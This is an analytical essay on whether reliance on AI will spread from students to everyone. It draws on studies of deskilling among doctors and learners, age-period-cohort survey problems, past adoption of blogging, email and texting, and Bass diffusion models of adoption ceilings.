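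Using the AI system may not have caused the fall in detection. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the system, and the clinics' work changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that they had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

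Even with the AI on, doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before it was introduced. Either their skills had declined so much that the AI made up only half of the loss, or something else about those months, such as the patients or the pace of work, lowered the rate both with and without the AI.

A Norwegian trial has since tested the question with a better design. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9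 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. Neither group's rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate at the start. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is consistent with a small loss but not with one as large as in Poland, though the two teams measured slightly different things.

Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, offer an explanation that would reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor who is used to AI prompts may look less carefully on days without them, and recover once the AI is gone for good. That would be a lapse of attention, which matters a great deal to patients but is fairly easy to reverse. The less experienced doctors were also still improving with practice, which could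 hide a loss of skill, and some did very few examinations in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later did better unaided than doctors who trained without it, but they compared only six doctors.

### Who shows the loss

Turkish teenagers, American adults and professional programmers all did worse after AI help, and this was true of programmers with two years' experience and those with ten. The evidence on veteran doctors is contested. These results help the forecast a little, because they give no reason to think that people who take up AI at 50 will be immune to whatever happens to students.

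How people use AI is more closely linked to how they do without it than age is, but it is less useful for the forecast. In the second of Liu and colleagues' trials, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final questions, against 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. Some of that gap must reflect differences between the people themselves, because those who ignored the assistant altogether solved 89 percent, well above the 77 percent of the group that never had one, and an assistant they didn't use can hardly have improved their fractions. The Turkish experiment gives firmer evidence because the researchers decided which classes got GPT Base and which got GPT Tutor, so the difference in exam results does come from the tools' design.

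The share of people who hand the work over also varies with the setting. It was 61 percent among online workers on flat pay, half of the 24 programmers in the table, and about a third of the AI users among Contractor and Reyes's undergraduates, whose pay depended on how well they did. Students in 2022 with an essay due soon had a strong reason to hand the work over. A forecaster who assumes their habits are typical of people in general will expect the same from those who use chatbots for other reasons.

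*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people used AI more when it cost them less to ask, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Shen and Tamkin expect bigger losses from tools that write code without waiting for a question, because composing a question takes some thought. If they are right, people who start with these later tools may end up more dependent than the students who started with a chat window.

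Studies that compare people working with and without AI are getting harder to run. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Everyone in their main study had used AI coding tools before, so the comparison group was AI users going without it for an hour. Comparisons with people who have never had AI will soon be possible only in narrow tasks or with young children.

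### The calculator

People regularly let skills fade when machines can do the work, and they are often right to. Many adults who learned long division at school would struggle with it now, and hardly anyone can still work out a square root by hand. A test that took away their calculators would show a large loss of skill, but few people would care.

Calculator users have good reasons not to keep practising arithmetic by hand. A calculator is cheap and nearly always within reach, so people almost never have to do without one outside a test. It is also right practically every time, so its user only needs enough number sense to notice a mistyped digit. And an adult who can't divide on paper can still do nearly everything else.

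GPT Base was unreliable, though models have improved enormously since 2023. The harder objection is that people need some skills to learn or use others. Liu and colleagues accept that fractions look like something to leave to a machine, but argue that a child who never masters them can't go on to algebra. Programmers have a similar problem. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the skill that suffered most was finding errors, which people need to check AI-written code. This argument weakens as the code improves. Doctors plainly still needed their colonoscopy skills in 2022. If the fall in Poland was a real loss of skill, patients were worse off than before even on the days when the AI was running.

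A forecast that people will depend on a tool can be right even if the dependence is harmless, as it is for a bookkeeper who relies on a calculator and can no longer add up a page of figures. But the calculator is a poor guide to AI in one respect, because it replaced only a few skills and the people who relied on it all gave up roughly the same ones. A chatbot can take over planning, spelling, debugging or none of these, depending on the user, and the skills students hand over first may not be the ones their parents would.

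## Whether young people keep their habits as they grow older

The forecast's second premise is that students who have a chatbot plan their essays will keep the habit after they graduate and apply it to whatever they do next. A survey in which young people use AI more than their parents do would fit this premise and several other futures equally well.

### Three reasons for one gap

Suppose, using invented figures, that in 2026 40 percent of 20-year-olds use AI every day, against 20 percent of 40-year-olds and 10 percent of 60-year-olds. The young may use it more because many of them are studying. This would be an age effect, which fades as people grow older. Or they may use it more because they were 16 when ChatGPT came out and formed their habits around it. This would be a cohort effect, which stays with people born around the same time. A period effect changes behaviour at every age at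 the same time, as a better product might. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, uses obesity to show that all three can act on one outcome. People tend to gain weight as they age, each generation keeps the eating habits of its childhood, and diets and jobs change for everyone.

The explanations lead to very different forecasts for 2046.

| Why the groups differ in 2026 | Daily users in 2046 among people aged 20 in 2026 | Daily users in 2046 among people aged 40 in 2026 |
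|---|---|---|
| Age effect only | 20% | 10% |
| Cohort effect only | 40% | 20% |
| Age effect, plus a period effect that adds 30 points for everyone | 50% | 40% |
| Cohort effect, plus the same period effect | 70% | 50% |

A period effect can't produce the gap by itself, because all the groups answered in the same year. But a single survey can't rule one out, because it has no other year to compare with. Its answers would fit a period effect of 30 points as well as one of zero or minus ten. They also fit Altman's comparison with smartphones, in which a change reaches young people first and everyone else a few years later. The gap in 2026 would then be only a delay, and both groups would reach 40 percent or more.

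### What repeated surveys add

Repeating a survey, or following the same people for years in a panel study, would help a good deal. Neither method fully separates the effects of age, birth year and current year, because a person's age always equals the current year minus their year of birth.

Suppose use changes by *a* percentage points for each extra year of age, *p* for each calendar year, and *c* for each later year of birth. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) gives the quantities that different studies measure. In a single survey, older people were also born earlier, so comparing them with younger people measures *a* − *c*. In the example this is −1 between the ages of 20 and 40, since use falls by 20 points over 20 years. People in a panel grow older as the calendar advances, so following them measures *a* + *p*. Comparing 20-year-olds in one year with 20-year-olds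 in another measures *p* + *c*. But *p* + *c* equals (*a* + *p*) − (*a* − *c*), so all three comparisons together give only two independent equations for three unknowns.

Suppose someone repeats the survey in 2046 and finds that 60 percent of 20-year-olds and 40 percent of 40-year-olds use AI daily. The people who were 20 in 2026 are still at 40 percent, but this doesn't prove that they kept their habits. They did if *a* = 0, *p* = 0 and *c* = 1, which means that nobody changes and people born each year start one point higher than those born the year before. But *a* = −1, *p* = 1 and *c* = 0 produces the same figures. In that case, people lose interest as they age, which lowers their daily use by a point a year, while better products raise it by the same amount.

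Fosse and Winship point out that a forecast which simply extends the straight-line trends is the same whichever explanation is right. The explanations give different forecasts when a trend stops. If AI products stopped improving in 2046, the people who were 20 in 2026 would still be at 40 percent in 2066 under the first explanation, but at 20 percent under the second. A forecaster with a single survey has no trend over time to extend, so can't avoid choosing between the explanations this way.

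To choose between the accounts, researchers have to assume something about one of the three trends, for example that ageing itself does not reduce people's interest in AI. Once they fix one trend, the data determine the other two. Bell wants researchers to state the assumption and defend it with theory, and warns that statistical methods that seem to need no assumption contain a hidden one. Researchers can also measure the suspected cause. If they suspect that students use AI because of coursework, they can ask survey respondents whether they have coursework.

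Only steady trends are this hard to separate, and graduation is a sudden change. If use fell in each graduating class the year it left college, repeated surveys would show the drop regardless of the underlying trends.

### Term time and holidays

Some student use rises and falls with the school year. According to OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026), ChatGPT users in the United States send more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, with more on Sunday evenings, and a little over 180 million a week in summer. OpenAI counts messages by topic, so the summer figure may include messages from teachers preparing lessons and parents helping with holiday work.

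Anthropic's records for its chatbot Claude show a similar pattern, though they are harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reports that coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations on the Claude.ai website between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. According to a footnote in the report, the drop was 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on break and 5 points where term was under way. The 7-point difference is a rough estimate of the effect of the holidays. Much of the rest probably came from new customers. Sign-ups rose around February, when Anthropic ran advertisements during the Super Bowl, and the newcomers included more casual users. Their questions, about sports results for example, can reduce coursework's share of conversations even if students ask as much as before.

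Web search data are consistent with this. In *From Search to GenAI Queries*, Ben-Zion, Michaeli and Finkelstein (2026) found that American searches for ChatGPT in Google's Science category followed the academic calendar in 2024–25, much as searches for kinetic energy did.

How evenly students use a chatbot over a term depends on the tool. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) examined four optional chatbots with built-in teaching restrictions, and nearly half of all their use fell in a single peak week. One got 60 percent of its semester's use in one exam week. Students with an unrestricted chatbot used it fairly evenly from week to week. That looks more like a settled habit than a last resort, but all of that use happened while they had coursework.

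Commentators have both underestimated and overestimated how much school holidays affect AI use. Fortune's article on the summer dip of 2023 also quoted François Chollet, an AI researcher, who argued that holidays only reduce use of apps that have finished growing, because new users hide any seasonal dip during a boom. This implied that ChatGPT had stopped growing, but it went on growing for years. In 2025, TechRadar credited returning students when daily traffic to OpenAI's models on OpenRouter rose from an average of 36.7 billion tokens (fragments of words) in June to 78.3 billion in September. But OpenRouter's customers are software developers, more than 5 million of them according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), so its traffic is weak evidence about homework.

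Students' use of AI also depends on their teachers' rules. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) covers three years of an introductory computing course. When AI was optional, about two-thirds of students used it to improve their essays, with no significant change between 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the teachers expected students to use it, and more than nine in ten did. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a survey of students at Middlebury College in Vermont, taken between December 2024 and February 2025. They rated their likelihood of using AI 39 percentage points lower under an explicit ban than with no restrictions. Some would presumably break the ban, but a stated drop that large suggests that many would also adjust to an employer's rules.

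Adults' use follows their circumstances too. In a later report, from June, Anthropic (2026) found that personal matters made up about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. Requests about taxes were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before Americans' tax returns were due, as on an average day in May, and had dropped sharply by 16 April. A graduate may therefore stop asking for help with essays and start asking about tax returns and work emails. Particular uses may well disappear while the habit of asking a chatbot survives, so a forecast about "students' habits" needs to specify which it means.

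### Following students into work

The best test would follow the same people from college into their first jobs, but the student panels so far are too short or too new. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) cites a study by Polyportis that followed 222 Dutch students for eight months. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, have started a larger panel, based at Dartmouth College, but have published only its first wave, collected between June and September 2026. That wave includes 332 students who had not yet started college, so later waves could show how starting college changes people's use of AI, though it would take longer to learn how leaving college changes it.

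For now, we can only compare different people. At Middlebury, 82.7 percent of students had used AI during the semester. Contractor and Reyes compare this with a national estimate that 32 percent of employed American adults used it at work at about the same time. If students use AI heavily because they are students, they will drift towards their colleagues' habits once they have jobs. If their generation is the reason, they will raise the average wherever they work. The two percentages are consistent with both explanations, as the invented survey illustrates.

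*A significant percentage of US law school grads rarely uses AI* (So, 2026) reports on a survey of American law graduates, many of whom seldom use AI although they have access to it. The survey appears to cover the class of 2022, which finished law school before ChatGPT existed, so it probably can't show whether habits formed as a student fade at work. At most it shows that young professionals don't take up AI just because an employer provides it.

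Companies' own records can make habits look more durable than they are. Anthropic compared people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, but acknowledged that it could not see people who had signed up a year before and since left. A record that covers only the people who stayed would also leave out the 6 percent of Middlebury students who had used AI for academic work in an earlier semester but were not using it in the current one.

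### Blogs, email and text messages

Enough time has passed to see whether earlier teenagers kept their habits as adults. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed teenagers and adults about the internet throughout the 2000s, when blogging, instant messaging and texting were new.

Lenhart, Purcell and colleagues found in *Social Media & Mobile Internet Use Among Teens and Young Adults* that 28 percent of American teenagers who used the internet kept a blog in 2006, and 14 percent in 2009. Both groups were the same age, so the drop reflects a change in what teenagers did rather than young bloggers growing up. Lenhart's explanation, in Pew Research Center's *Blogging among teens and young adults drops to half*, was that status updates on sites like Facebook had taken over much of what blogs did for teenagers. Among internet users aged 18 to 29, the share with a blog also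 fell, from 24 percent in 2007 to 15 percent in 2009, while among those over 30 it rose from 7 to 11 percent.

A 2006 forecast that blogging would spread from the young to the old would have been right for a few years, to a small extent, but young people were giving up blogging at the same time. A vaguer forecast, that most people would write about their lives online, would have been much more accurate. By 2009, 73 percent of online teenagers used social networking sites, up from 55 percent in 2006, and 47 percent of online adults did. Similarly, the forecast that "people will type essay questions into a chat window" is more likely to be wrong than "people will get software to do some of their writing", because it is more specific.

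Teenagers also seemed to be abandoning email. In focus groups for Pew Research Center's *Teens and Technology* (2005), they described it as something for talking to "old people" and institutions, or for sending complicated instructions to large groups. Only 5 percent of online teenagers used email most often to reach friends, while 24 percent used instant messaging most often. Pew raised the possibility that email was beginning a slow decline. Five years later, Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, told a conference that the way to learn "what people like us will do tomorrow" was to look at teenagers, according to The Next Web's *Why Facebook wants you to believe that "email is dead"* (2010). Because only 11 percent of them emailed daily, she said, email was "probably going away". Facebook had a competing product, so her forecast deserves the same skepticism as Altman's.

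Pew Research Center pointed out at the time that most teenagers did use email, but less often, and mainly to reach adults and institutions. They would soon deal with both much more. By 2014 the teenagers of the 2005 report were in their twenties, and email was still the tool that workers valued most. According to the summary of that year's survey (Pew Research Center, 2014), 61 percent of workers who used the internet called email very important to their job, and 4 percent said so of social media. MarketingProfs, reporting on the same survey, puts the figure for email at 78 percent among office workers and 25 percent among everyone else. The survey covered workers of all ages, so it can't prove that the teenagers who had scorned email later came to value it. But the gap between office workers and the rest makes it likely that how much people value email depends on their job, and most 15-year-olds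 don't yet have an office job.

Texting, by contrast, has become an ordinary way for people of all ages to reach one another. A third of American teenagers had sent a text message by the time of the 2005 report, and two-thirds were texting by 2009. Texting doesn't depend on being at school, and it becomes more useful as more people do it. It could also spread directly from young to old, since 29 percent of the teenagers who used instant messaging or texting in 2005 already used them to talk to their parents.

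In 2005, it would have been hard to predict that texting would become teenagers' main way of contacting friends. Anyone forecasting from the most popular habits of the time would have chosen the landline, which 51 percent of online teenagers said they used most often to contact friends. Only 3 percent said texting, and Pew called instant messaging the backbone of their digital lives.

### Digital natives

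The theory behind Sandberg's rule is that of "digital natives", a term the American education writer Marc Prensky popularised in 2001 for people who had grown up with computers and video games. He argued that they thought and learned differently from their elders, whom he called digital immigrants, which amounts to claiming a large and permanent cohort effect. The Australian researchers Sue Bennett, Karl Maton and Lisa Kervin reviewed the evidence in 2008 and found little support for this claim, because young people's skills and interests varied too much, perhaps as much within the generation as between generations.

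The same variation shows up among students using AI. At Middlebury, 87.4 percent of natural science majors had used it during the semester, compared with 53.8 percent of literature majors, though they were of the same generation and attended the same small college. A single forecast for the "AI native" generation would not fit both groups.

Pollsters have become more cautious about comparing generations. Pew Research Center announced in 2023 that it would usually do so only with data gathered by similar methods over a long period, and would try to control for other differences between the groups. But cohort effects are real. Pew's *Age and generations* describes how Americans who turned 18 under Richard Nixon, a president who resigned in disgrace, have tended to vote more Democratic than people slightly older or younger. Voting habits that begin around that age can evidently last for decades.

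AI could leave a mark of this kind if pupils never learn certain skills. Someone who learned to plan a report before 2022 and then left the planning to a chatbot can probably relearn it, but someone who never learned may need the chatbot for as long as their work involves reports. The Turkish pupils who did worse after practising with GPT Base missed only an hour's learning, and nobody has shown that such losses add up over years of school. If they do, a generation could use AI much less after graduation and still depend on it.

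## What the early part of an adoption curve can tell

Even if today's students ask chatbots for advice all their lives, society won't come to depend on AI as they do unless other people take up the habit. The forecast's third premise is that other people will. The fast growth of AI use, which people who believe this premise often cite, doesn't by itself show how far the habit will spread, because a technology that ends up reaching 40 percent of a population can grow just as fast at first as one that ends up reaching 80 percent.

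### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, turned Rogers's account of diffusion into an equation that forecasters of new products still use. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, review its many descendants. The basic version starts from the people who will eventually adopt a product. F is the share of them who have done so by time t, which the examples below count in years from launch. New adopters can only come from the remaining share, 1 − F, and those people adopt at a rate of p + qF:

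F′(t) = (1 − F)(p + qF)

The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people adopt regardless of how many others have, perhaps because they saw an advertisement or have an essay to write. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that rate rises as more people adopt and others hear about the product from friends or see colleagues using it. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.5, people who have yet to adopt do so at a rate of 1 percent a year just after launch. Once half of the eventual adopters have the product, the rate for the other half is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 26 percent a year.

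The solution to the equation is an S-shaped curve:

F(t) = (1 − E) / (1 + (q/p)E), where E = exp(−(p + q)t)

E starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero, so F climbs from 0 to 100 percent. F climbs fastest at time ln(q/p)/(p + q). If q is much larger than p, as it usually is, a little under half of the eventual adopters have the product at that time.

F always reaches 100 percent because it leaves out everyone who will never adopt. To get the share of the whole population that has adopted, a forecaster multiplies F by the ceiling, m, which is the share that will ever adopt. If m is 40 percent, adoption levels off at 40 percent of the population. Most people who predict that everyone will use AI as students do are implicitly making a claim about m.

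### Two curves with the same beginning

Let N = mF be the share of the whole population that has adopted. Multiplying out the brackets in the equation gives the number of new adopters at any moment:

N′ = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

The first term is the small rate of adoption at launch, when N is zero. The second makes adoption grow roughly exponentially, at a rate of q − p. The third slows it down, and is the only term in which m, the ceiling, appears without p. But the third term depends on N², which is only 0.09 percent when 3 percent of people have adopted, so it hardly affects the early data, and those data contain little information about the ceiling.

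Two invented products illustrate this. Curve A has a ceiling m of 40 percent, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.5. Curve B has a ceiling of 80 percent, with p = 0.005 and q = 0.495. In both, pm is 0.004 and q − p is 0.49, so the first two terms are identical.

| Years after launch | Adopters on curve A | Adopters on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 21% | 28% |
| 12 | 36% | 64% |
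| Eventually | 40% | 80% |

At 3 percent adoption, product A is gaining 1.76 percentage points a year and product B 1.81. At 20 percent, A is gaining 5.2 and B 7.7. By then the difference is easy to see, but A's growth has already started to slow.

Pollsters who interviewed 5,000 randomly chosen people in year 5 could not tell the two products apart, because the curves are only half a point apart and the margin of error on a result near 8 percent would be about 0.7 points either way. A forecaster who got everything else right could still be wrong about the final number of users by a factor of two.

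### Estimating a ceiling from a short series

Forecasters can still fit a Bass curve to a few years of data and get an estimate of the ceiling, m. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997), Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien examined how good such estimates are. They noted that in earlier studies the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already adopted when the data ended. They then refitted the model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. When the observed number of adopters rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent and the estimate of q fell by about 10 percent.

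Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data that followed the Bass model, since real products might not. The estimates drifted by about the same amount. In conditions typical of marketing, the fitted ceiling could be 20 percent too low and q, the imitation coefficient, 30 percent too high. They argue that a short, smooth, slightly noisy series contains too little information to separate the model's three parameters, so a curve with stronger imitation and a lower ceiling fits it almost as well as the true one. Researchers often make a poor model more flexible, but when Van den Bulte and Lilien tried this on six innovations, the estimates drifted more.

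*Forecasting* (2020), a general review of the field, describes the same bias in fits of the logistic curve, which is closely related to the Bass curve but has no p. Whatever software the forecaster uses, the fitted curve tends to flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. The review advises forecasters who have several plausible fits to prefer the one with the highest ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) adds that such fits tend to put the turning point close to the present. One of its examples is a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. A little over a year later, the count was at least ten times as high.

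If these biases carried over to AI, forecasters who fitted curves to its early growth would underestimate its eventual adoption. But the errors don't always go in that direction. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2001) repeats the exercise and lists the estimated ceiling after each added observation. For CT scanners the estimate rose from 29.5 percent with 11 half-years of data to 40.9 percent with 18. For ultrasound it fell from 100 percent with 11 years of data to 80 percent with 14, and for air conditioners it fell from 28.6 to 22.5 percent. Bemmaor and Lee link the direction of the drift to the skew of the full diffusion curve, which a forecaster with only the early part doesn't know. In their model, the skew depends on how much potential buyers differ in their readiness to buy.

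Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the estimated ceiling should be below 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. Some forecasters go further and trust no ceiling estimated before the midpoint. These rules are useful for judging a forecast afterwards but hard to apply at the time, because a forecaster can't tell whether growth has reached half of the ceiling without knowing the ceiling. At 20 percent adoption, for example, product A is halfway to its ceiling and product B is a quarter of the way.

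Even data from beyond the midpoint don't guarantee a good estimate of the ceiling. Purchases of CT scanners peaked in the ninth half-year, and Bemmaor and Lee's first estimate already used data from after that peak. The estimated ceiling still rose by more than a third afterwards. Their estimates for hybrid corn were much steadier, staying between 93 and 100 percent with 12 to 15 years of data on one group of farmers.

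### A limit on what anyone could learn

Better statistics could in principle remove bias from a forecast, but early adoption data may still contain too little information to estimate the ceiling, the number of people who eventually adopt. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) assumes a forecaster who knows that the Bass model is exactly right, the date of every adoption, and even how strongly people imitate one another. For a product with M eventual adopters, any estimate of M that is right on average still needs more than about M to the power of two-thirds observed adoptions before its error is smaller than M itself. When nearly all adoption comes from imitation, reaching that point takes two-thirds of the time to the peak in new adopters.

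When many people adopt without prompting from others, as in curves A and B, adopters accumulate sooner and the limit comes earlier. Someone with a perfect record of every adoption could tell the two curves' ceilings apart well before year 5, but a pollster with a few thousand interviews could not. A company like OpenAI has something closer to a perfect record, but only for its own product, and it counts accounts rather than people. It also cannot be sure that the Bass model holds.

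Baek and colleagues also tested their result on American records of doctor visits for flu-like illness, which follow a similar equation. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts of its height were still wrong by more than 50 percent, and at the peak itself about 40 percent were. But when the researchers supplied the true size of the affected population, almost 90 percent of forecasts were within 50 percent of the true height by the two-thirds point. The speed of spread was easy to estimate, and nearly all the error came from not knowing the size of the affected population.

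They therefore suggest using outside information about the ceiling. In the spring of 2020 they estimated the ceiling for American regions where COVID-19 had already peaked and applied those estimates to similar regions where it had not. Early in the outbreak this worked much better than fitting each region separately. No country or age group is known to have finished adopting AI. Forecasters could borrow ceilings from older technologies, but some of those surprised forecasters at the time.

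The Bass model also treats all potential adopters alike, which Sandberg and colleagues think hides a deeper difficulty. Early data come entirely from innovators and early adopters, and if those people behave differently from the rest, their adoption cannot show where the curve will turn or stop. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with a curve that grows at a constant percentage rate until it reaches half its ceiling and only then starts to slow. Before the halfway point, even unlimited error-free data could not distinguish a ceiling of 50 from one of 500. Fitting a Bass curve would still give a precise number, but the precision would come from the forecaster's assumption that later adopters are like the first.

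### Copying others and learning from their results

In the Bass model, every adopter raises the chance that others will follow, even one who regrets the purchase. But people often wait to see how the innovation works out for others, which is more sensible. In 2009 the economist H. Peyton Young compared these two processes mathematically. Under contagion, people adopt after coming into contact with adopters, roughly as the Bass model assumes. Under social learning, they adopt once they have seen enough evidence that the innovation is worthwhile, and initial sceptics need more evidence.

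Contagion and social learning produce different patterns of early growth. In the Bass model of contagion, the percentage growth in adopters slows from the first day. On curve A, the number of users grows by 97 percent in the third year, 75 percent in the fourth and 62 percent in the fifth. Social learning can make percentage growth speed up for a while, because each new adopter produces results that others can inspect, and good results may win over many doubters at about the same time. Young tested this on the spread of hybrid corn in Iowa, the best-known case in the field, and argued that the data fit learning better than contagion.

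For that study, published in 1943, the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 farmers in two Iowa communities about when they had first planted hybrid seed. The seed yielded roughly a fifth more than ordinary corn, but farmers had to buy it again every year. About 10 percent of the farmers had adopted it by 1933, about 40 percent by 1936, and all but two by 1941. Bass curves fit these histories well, and Bemmaor and Lee's estimates for a corn series ending in 1941 put p below one ten-thousandth and q at around 0.9. But q would be high whether the farmers did almost nothing but imitate each other or studied each other's harvests, so a good fit can't show which they were doing.

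How the farmers used the seed is more informative. The first adopters usually tried hybrid corn on a small part of their land and took years to plant all their corn with it. Later adopters started with more of their land and took less time to switch completely. Rogers argued that their neighbours' fields had served as a trial for them. Other changes may explain part of the difference, because the severe droughts of 1934 and 1936 showed how well the hybrids coped with dry weather, and the seed was also improving.

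The first Iowa farmers to adopt hybrid corn, around 1930, planted only small plots of it, so a forecast based on their use would have greatly underestimated its importance. If people take up AI in the same way, its early users could also be a poor guide because of their caution. Someone who starts using a chatbot after colleagues have tested it for three years has less reason to begin with trivial questions, and may give it important work in the first month.

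A farmer can learn most of what he needs to know about a corn seed from its price and a neighbour's harvest. The drawbacks of AI are harder to see. A student can see within minutes that a chatbot has produced a decent essay, but neither the student nor anyone watching can easily see what the student failed to learn. The Turkish pupils with GPT Base didn't notice it either. People who learn about AI from such users would get good information about its benefits and poor information about its drawbacks. This would help AI spread and make later users' dependence harder for both them and forecasters to foresee.

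Learning from early users' results can also stop a technology from spreading, which copying in the Bass model never does. If those results are disappointing, or good only for people who write essays or code, others have reason to stay away.

### How fast AI has spread

Deming and two other economists, Alexander Bick and Adam Blandin, have compared the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet, using older government surveys and their own national surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64. In August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, 54.6 percent of their respondents used generative AI, up from 44.6 percent a year earlier. By comparison, 19.7 percent of Americans used a PC three years after IBM launched its first personal computer in 1981, and 30.1 percent used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

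The comparison depends on which products mark the start, since people could buy personal computers before 1981 and developers could use generative AI before ChatGPT, but the gap is large enough to remain if the start dates move somewhat. The difference in price matters more. A PC cost thousands of dollars in the 1980s, whereas anyone with a phone could use ChatGPT for free. A low price speeds adoption even among people who don't expect to use a product much. When the economists looked only at use at work in 2024, generative AI had spread about as fast as the PC had.

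If "use" means having used AI at all, the third premise is close to true in the United States, and the early part of the curve no longer matters much. At least 55 percent of working-age Americans have already used generative AI, so the ceiling in that group can't be lower than that, and a forecast of 100 percent would be too high by less than a factor of two.

But the habits that made students look like a preview, such as consulting a chatbot before every important decision, are far less common than having tried one, and each has its own adoption curve and ceiling. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that workers used generative AI for 5.7 percent of all work hours in August 2025, up from 4.1 percent in November 2024. That series is still at the stage where curves A and B look alike.

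The basic Bass model counts everyone who has ever adopted a product and has no term for people who stop using it. Langrené and colleagues describe a version that does. If curve A lost a tenth of its users every year, and those who left were as easy to win back as new people are to win, current users would settle at about 32 percent of the population instead of 40. Gen Z's use levelled off in surveys from 2025 and 2026, which could reflect this kind of balance between people joining and leaving, a ceiling, or a pause.

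### Forecasts of the next few years

Anthropic's estimates of how Claude use is spreading across the United States show how quickly a forecast from a short series can change. In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that states with little use per person were catching up with the leaders, and calculated that use per person would be equal across the country in two to five years if the trend continued. That estimate was based on three months of change, starting from August 2025. In its March report, with another three months of data, Anthropic changed the estimate to five to nine years.

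Claude usage per person was still converging across US states, but more slowly. The top five states' share fell from 30 percent in August 2025 to 24 percent in February 2026, and it would be about 10 percent if usage were equal. Anthropic didn't fit a Bass curve, but it had the same difficulty, because a few early observations gave an estimate of the pace but little evidence of whether it would last. The first states to use Claude heavily were also unusual in having more computer and mathematical professionals than most. Between countries, usage became slightly more unequal over the same period, with the top 20 countries' share of usage per person rising from 45 to 48 percent.

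Experts can use knowledge that isn't in the curve, such as what AI companies are planning and how slowly hospitals buy software. Yet Tetlock and Karger's panel forecast that AI use would reach 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, close to a straight-line projection. If the share kept rising by as many percentage points a year as it did between November 2024 and August 2025, it would reach about 17 percent at the end of 2030. If it kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach about 59 percent. Two surveys nine months apart fit both projections, so the experts' choice of a figure near the lower one must come from their judgement about workplaces or from caution.

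The panel forecast that daily companionship, which is closer to emotional dependence, will rise from about 6 to 15 percent of adults by 2030. On both curve A and curve B, a habit takes about two years to grow from 6 to 15 percent. The experts allowed about five years, so they expected slower growth than either curve shows. Even if they are right, 15 percent in 2030 would be consistent with a final level of either 20 or 80 percent.

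## What surveys show about the young and everyone else

If AI use has already reached its ceiling in any group, it is most likely the group that started first. The main evidence that it has comes from Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026). Gallup, an American polling company, ran the survey with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity, and GSV Ventures, an education technology investor. Gallup and its partners asked more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29, whom they call Gen Z, how often they used AI in their daily lives. Of these, 51 percent used it at least weekly, up from 47 percent a year before, which Gallup treats as no real change. Another 31 percent used it monthly or every few months, and 19 percent never used it.

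Gallup is right not to call the change growth, but the survey doesn't rule growth out. According to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the survey had 1,572 respondents and a margin of error of 3.6 points. The margin on the difference between two surveys is larger, about 5 points if the earlier one was the same size, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 9.

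A plateau is still the more natural reading, because AI became much easier to get at school over the same year and use barely moved. The share of pupils whose school had rules on AI rose from 51 to 74 percent, and the share who could open AI tools on a school computer rose from 36 to 49 percent. Where schools had rules, the share permitting AI for schoolwork also rose, from 55 to 65 percent. Lack of access evidently wasn't the main reason the remaining pupils didn't use AI.

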